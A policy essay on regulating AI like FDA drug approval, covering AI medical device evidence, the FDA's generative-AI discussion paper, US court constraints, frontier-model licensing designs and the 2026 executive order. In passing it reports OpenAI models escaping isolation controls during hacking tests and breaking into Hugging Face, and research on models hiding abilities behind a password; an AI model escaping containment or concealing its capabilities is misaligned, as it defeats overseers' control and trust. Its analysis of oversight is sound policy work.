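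*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a broader definition of evidence and found that 505 of 903 devices had some kind of clinical performance study, 218 had none, and the records for 180 were unclear. Companies recalled 2.6 per cent of the devices with a study and 7.8 per cent of those without. After adjusting for other differences, the estimated one-year recall risk for a typical device was 3.7 per cent with a study and 4.9 per cent without, with wide and overlapping margins of error. There were only 43 recalls in all, so the link between missing studies and recalls is plausible but weak.

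The public often can't judge the evidence that does exist. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, examined the documents for 691 cleared devices and found that 46.7 per cent didn't report the study design and six reported data from randomised trials. Insurers may not make up for this, as Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that insurers cover cleared devices whether or not anybody has shown that patients benefit, which weakens the second check that AI Now admired in the drug market.

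Some of this leniency is reasonable. A program that measures a heart chamber for a cardiologist to check doesn't need a trial with thousands of patients, and accuracy may be the right end point. Products that escape review can do worse. Epic, a hospital software supplier, sold a sepsis warning system without FDA clearance, and more than half of US hospitals deployed it. In the study that Abulibdeh and colleagues cite, the system missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18 per cent of all hospitalised patients.

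The FDA's record supports AI Now's claim that a regulator can review many applications, but not the hope that review alone will produce the knowledge that drug trials produce. If an AI agency can approve products because they resemble earlier ones, it could end up approving most products without learning whether they work.

### The FDA's questions about generative AI

Generative AI, which produces text or images, brings the general-purpose problem into medicine. Whether the FDA has authorised a generative device depends on how the term is defined. The Congressional Research Service found none by June 2026, and The Medical Futurist found none by September, but Innolitics points to UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model for conversation on top of a fixed protocol.

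On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions. The paper is not guidance and proposes no change in policy, and the agency leaves open whether it would need new legal powers. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes the agency as saying that a generative device may have too many possible inputs and outputs for the usual testing to be practical.

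The FDA's tentative answer is to assess a device somewhat as medical boards assess doctors, who also aren't tested on every case they will meet. The manufacturer would first test the device on benchmarks, for example to see whether it recognises an emergency or strays from its purpose when a user manipulates it. The manufacturer would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, perhaps by replaying old cases, using actors as patients or running a prospective trial. The FDA could demand more evidence for devices that act more independently or whose mistakes would be more serious. For example, it could demand more for advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care than for advice on a cream for poison ivy.

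Comparing a device with a doctor also has a weakness. An exam is informative about doctors partly because people who can answer hard questions can usually answer easy ones too. AI systems fail less predictably, so a high benchmark score is weaker evidence about cases the benchmark leaves out.

On foundation models, the FDA comes close to AI Now's position. It would evaluate the finished device, not the model alone. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a model developer could voluntarily file information with the agency, and device makers could then cite that information with the developer's permission. Filing wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). AI Now wanted documentation to be mandatory, and the FDA's own doubts suggest why, since it asks what would make the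 files useful when developers have "limited incentive to disclose."

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, whose clients would save money, favours this because a trial tests only one version of a product, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody foresaw. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) observes that the FDA has suggested a similar trade for other devices but been reluctant to make it. One reason for reluctance is that the trade would postpone the burden of proof until the product was on sale, when the FDA is weak. The trade would be safer if permission to sell expired unless the company produced the promised data.

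Comments closed on 19 October. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal 2027.

### What American courts would allow

A federal agency with the FDA's powers over AI would face lawsuits, and AI Now set out the likely grounds in 2024. Under the *major questions doctrine*, an agency can't decide a matter of vast economic and political significance unless Congress has clearly given it the power. Compulsory approval of AI models would almost certainly be such a matter, so it would be risky to base it on an old statute. The 2023 executive order on AI based its reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. In February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held that a 1977 emergency-powers law didn't authorise the president's tariffs. Three of the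 six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, which suggests it may restrain presidents as well as agencies.

For four decades, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Since the *Loper Bright* decision in June 2024, judges decide the meaning themselves. If Congress required approval for "frontier models" without defining them, a court would ultimately decide whether the term covered a small model adapted from a large one. AI Now's example of a vulnerable rule was the FDA's rule regulating laboratories' own tests as medical devices, which a federal court in Texas struck down in March 2025.

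AI Now advises Congress to give a new agency express power to interpret ambiguities and resolve major questions. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still delegate the definition of particular terms. A general power to resolve major questions looks much less secure, because the major questions doctrine exists to stop agencies from relying on vague grants of authority. Congress would do better to state explicitly which models developers need approval for. AI Now also worried that courts might find that Congress had delegated too much of its lawmaking power. That risk has receded somewhat since June 2025, when the Supreme Court rejected such a challenge to a telecoms fund in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*.

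A rule for AI could conflict with the First Amendment however clearly it is drafted. AI Now suggests that a rule triggered by sale may be safer than one triggered by marketing, since marketing is speech. But developers also choose which data to leave out of training and which requests a chatbot refuses, and these choices resemble social media moderation. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated much of that moderation as protected expression, although it sent the cases back to the lower courts. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is itself speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat it as speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death.

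Companies could challenge even compulsory documentation in court. Courts tend to accept laws that make companies disclose plain facts about their products. But in September 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over another California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. An agency could probably defend a test of whether a model can break into computers more easily than a test of whether its answers are accurate or fair.

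## What would licensing frontier models involve, and how close has the United States come to it?

In early December 2026 the United States still had no law requiring a licence to train or release a frontier model. But that year the White House set up a voluntary review of new models and used export controls that forced one company to withdraw a model for several weeks.

### Why wait for permission?

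*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, made an influential case for stronger rules. It argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, sometimes only after release, and that developers don't know how to prevent people from misusing a released model. Copies can also spread quickly, because anyone who obtains a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, can run it without the developer's help.

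"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" proposed government-backed safety standards and a requirement that developers register and report. A regulator could enforce the standards by penalising companies that broke them or by requiring a licence in advance. The paper described self-regulation as a useful start but not enough.

The best argument for requiring developers to get permission first is that copies of a model can spread. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded or a foreign government has stolen. The argument is weaker for a model that only its developer hosts, as long as the developer keeps the weights secure. The developer can switch off such a model, much as a drug company can stop shipments.

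### From training permit to deployment card

*Certified Safe* contains the most detailed design for a licence. It copies aircraft certification more than drug approval, partly because an aircraft maker and its regulator negotiate a list of requirements for each new design. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would license the model, and other rules would cover the products that companies build on it.

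A developer would first report how much computation it planned to use, and would need authorisation to train if the total exceeded 10^26 operations. In its application, it would describe the model, the training data, the safety measures and the security of the data centre, and forecast how well the model would score at set points during training. A board of officials and independent experts would check the forecasts. The developer would have a reason to forecast accurately, because forecasting too high would mean paying for security it didn't need, and forecasting too low could get its training run paused.

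Officials would then monitor the training, which usually takes several months. If the model matched the best existing systems a third of the way through and was still improving fast, the board could stop the run. During those months the two sides would also agree on what the developer had to prove about the finished model and which experiments it would use to do so.

Aviation rules show how exact such requirements can be. An airliner's emergency lights must work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing, and a twin-engined aircraft must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 per cent from 400 feet. Unusual designs must meet extra conditions, and the Airbus A380 had 32. A model that could browse the web by itself might similarly have to obey the files that list which pages of a website automated visitors should avoid.

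After training, the developer would run the experiments and submit the results. Officials would have full access to the model, repeat a sample of the experiments and perhaps add secret ones. If the model failed a requirement, the developer could alter it and redo many of the tests, or ask to release it in a more limited setting where that requirement didn't apply.

A successful developer would receive a "model deployment card" stating where and how it could use the model. Any other deployment would be illegal. The developer would still have to retest the model periodically, report incidents and admit inspectors, who could suspend the certificate.

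Unlike the FDA's process, this one tests only for safety and omits the test of efficacy that made AI Now's proposal distinctive. It also starts much earlier than a review of finished products. An incident in July 2026 supports starting early. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published by OpenAI, describes how OpenAI's models escaped their isolation controls during internal tests of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rule that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent this. In September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method. It admitted that it couldn't yet make such documents as rigorous as those in aviation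 or nuclear power.

### Five unsolved difficulties

*Certified Safe* lists 13 possible problems with its own scheme and rates five of them "deep", meaning that approval can't work well until somebody makes progress on them.

- **Secret deployment.** A company could use an unapproved model internally, or get one model approved and release another. Researchers have shown that a model can hide its abilities until somebody enters a password.
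- **An incomplete list of requirements.** The regulator has to think of every serious danger in advance, and a long list of precise tests may give false confidence.
- **Unreliable experiments.** Even when everyone agrees on a requirement, there may be no good test for it.
- **A threshold that goes out of date.** Better methods let developers achieve the same abilities with less computation.
- **Delay.** Slow reviews could cost the United States its lead over other countries.

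The second and third difficulties are the most serious, because more inspectors or heavier fines wouldn't solve them. Aviation regulators can require 10 minutes of emergency lighting because they know what passengers need to get out of an aircraft. Nobody has comparable knowledge of which test scores make a model safe. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objects that even developers with full access to their models can't eliminate *hallucinations*, the false statements that models present as fact, so a government certificate would provide "at most a false sense of security". This is a good reason not to certify a model as safe in general, but not to skip a test for a particular danger, such as whether the model can break into a power company's computers.

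### The case that licensing would cause stagnation

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson argued against licensing in R Street's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* in June 2023, calling it part of a "dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". They pointed out that the United States has never had a regulator for general-purpose technologies such as software or computers, and has led the digital economy without one.

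Thierer and Chilson also doubted that an AI agency would have any special expertise. A regulator needs to understand transport to decide whether an AI system is safe in a car, and policing to decide whether police should use one. Existing agencies have that knowledge, so a single AI regulator would have to duplicate much of the government. It would also be prone to regulatory capture, since the leading companies would help write the rules and could use them to burden smaller rivals. They would rather examine each use of AI, find the serious risks that nobody is handling, and give the work to an agency that knows the field.

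The argument about expertise is a convincing objection to an agency for all AI, but a less convincing one to a small office that tests frontier models for a few extreme dangers, because that work requires specialised knowledge, some of it secret.

Their 2026 follow-up, *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, focuses on delay. The FDA approved the beta blocker propranolol in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it, but didn't approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The article cites estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. Developing a drug and registering it with the FDA takes 10 to 15 years, whereas AI models "often come and go in just 10–15 months".

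Those figures cover all of a drug's development, so they overstate the delay caused by review. But even the 6 to 10 months that *Certified Safe* gives for the FDA's review alone would use up 40 to 100 per cent of a model's commercial life. A 90-day review would take 20 to 30 per cent of it, and a 30-day review about 7 to 10 per cent. An AI regulator would therefore have to work far faster than the FDA, and *Certified Safe* proposes saving time by planning the tests while the model trains.

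The follow-up also objects that requiring prior approval for a tool that produces speech looks like censorship in advance. However, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

### From Mythos to the executive order

The Trump administration at first rejected this kind of oversight. In the spring of 2026, officials started to consider vetting models before release, after Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. A Lawfare podcast with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, covered the plans and why the executive branch lacks clear legal authority to make vetting compulsory.

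On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was considering letting companies release advanced models only after they had been "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". The White House soon softened this position. Its chief of staff, Susie Wiles, promised that the president would empower "America's great innovators, not bureaucracy".

President Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May, but the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, had telephoned that morning, reportedly to warn that a voluntary review could become licensing and help China catch up. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. Days before the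 planned signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other allies of the president's movement had pressed for a stricter approach, urging him to make testing mandatory.

The president signed a version of the order on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models have hacking abilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". That limited release may come well before the public gets the model. One clause bars reading this part of the order as authorizing "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

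The draft had allowed 90 days. The shorter period is less of a burden on developers and leaves officials with fewer models to examine at once. Frazier and Rozenshtein note that companies recently released six models in three months. At that rate, about six models would be under review at any time with a 90-day window, and about two with a 30-day window.

The arrangement resembles the 1938 drug law, except that the law gave officials 60 days to object and the order gives them no right to object.

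### Fable, GPT-5.6 and an unpublished framework

The government soon found another way to stop a release, using export controls. When Anthropic decided to widen access to Mythos and another model, Claude Fable, the administration barred foreign nationals from using them, even those living in the United States. Londoño (2026) reports in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that Anthropic found the rule so hard to apply that it shut the models down for everyone. The administration was concerned about a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that another company had reported.

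Fable was back on the market by mid-July, after weeks of private negotiation. Anthropic had added new safeguards, and the service switched to weaker models more often. OpenAI had meanwhile delayed GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request.

On 3 August an official confirmed that the voluntary framework required by the order was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework covers tests of models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #79* on 18 August that the White House had decided not to release the framework publicly, and it was still unpublished in September.

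The differences from drug approval are large:

| | FDA approval of a drug | Federal control of frontier models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | The company may not sell the drug without approval | The company may release a model without review, unless officials use some other power |
| Published standard | The law requires evidence of safety and efficacy, and the FDA publishes guidance on it | The benchmark is classified and the White House has withheld the framework |
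| Burden of proof | On the company | On nobody before release, though Anthropic had to satisfy officials to get Fable back |
| Reasons | The FDA publishes its analysis of approved drugs and, since 2025, its rejection letters | The public learned of the case against Fable from the press |
| Appeal | Within the agency, then in court | The order gives companies no enforceable rights, and Anthropic had to negotiate |

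The controls would also have been hard to challenge in court, because export-control law exempts most such decisions from the usual judicial review. Anthropic therefore had fewer protections than a drug company whose application the FDA rejects, although the FDA has much more power.

### Licensing in disguise?

Londoño, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". Cato opposes FDA-style approval for AI, but Londoño thinks the informal version may be worse because the White House can punish a company it dislikes with any available legal tool. A formal regulator has to act within limits set by Congress, explain its decisions and hear objections. Londoño wants Congress to pass a law that covers only significant risks and puts checks on the officials who apply it.

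The criticism of the procedure is sound, but the Fable episode doesn't show, as Londoño infers, that companies which refuse the voluntary tests can expect retaliation. By Anthropic's account, which Londoño also reports, the company had worked with officials to test the model and been assured that it was safe. The episode suggests that taking the tests doesn't protect a company, which gives developers less reason to volunteer. Drug companies, by contrast, accept the FDA's demands partly because approval settles whether they may sell the drug.

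Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that without an orderly process, the government would improvise under pressure when a threat appeared. The order signed a week later didn't prevent this, because it gave officials a way to examine models but no agreed way to act on what they found.

Unlike Cato, commentators at Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argued that review should be mandatory. Developers could then no longer decline it, but the change would take an act of Congress, and companies would still have to guess what they had to prove if the benchmark were secret. Data & Society, a research institute, objected that testing frontier models is too narrow. The federal framework supports this objection, since a model could pass every test of its hacking ability and still power a hiring tool that discriminates.

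### Hinton's proposal

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that underlies modern AI, revived the comparison on a podcast on 6 October. He wants an FDA-style approval system for AI, as Shibu (2026) reported in *He Helped Create Modern AI*. The idea had come up at a closed briefing for US senators that Hinton had just attended, according to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese article about the interview. He said that persuading the FDA to accept a drug takes about a billion dollars' worth of work, and he thought AI companies should face at least that kind of requirement. He also guessed that things might get much worse within a year or two, as companies use AI to improve AI, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026).

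The proposal would put the burden of proof on the developer, as AI Now also wanted. But Hinton's own timetable is a reason not to copy the FDA closely. Phase 3 trials of a single drug can take four years, and Congress would first have to create the regulator. If the danger is a year or two away, the government would need something it could set up faster, even if it provided less proof of safety.

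### Alternatives to a licence

The AI industry could run its own regulator under government supervision. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does this for American stockbrokers, who must join it and pay for it. It writes rules, examines firms and fines them, while a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. An AI equivalent could pay enough to hire experts and update its tests quickly. But AI companies would be funding their own regulator, and critics already object to the FDA's fees for the same reason.

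*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal from November, would put independent examiners inside the companies. It compares them with the Pentagon staff who work in weapons factories and watch production. Federal agencies would also publish a scale of hazard levels within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, with stronger safeguards required at each level. The scale would supply the public standard that the White House's review lacks. The examiners might notice an unapproved model in use inside the company, which *Certified Safe* describes as the hardest kind of evasion to detect. However, examiners who spend years in one company may come to share its views.

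States can act without Congress, and California has chosen to require disclosure. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employee whistleblowers. Developers don't need California's permission to release a model, but they can be fined up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow their own published plan. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect how California implements the law to influence AI policy elsewhere in the United States and abroad.
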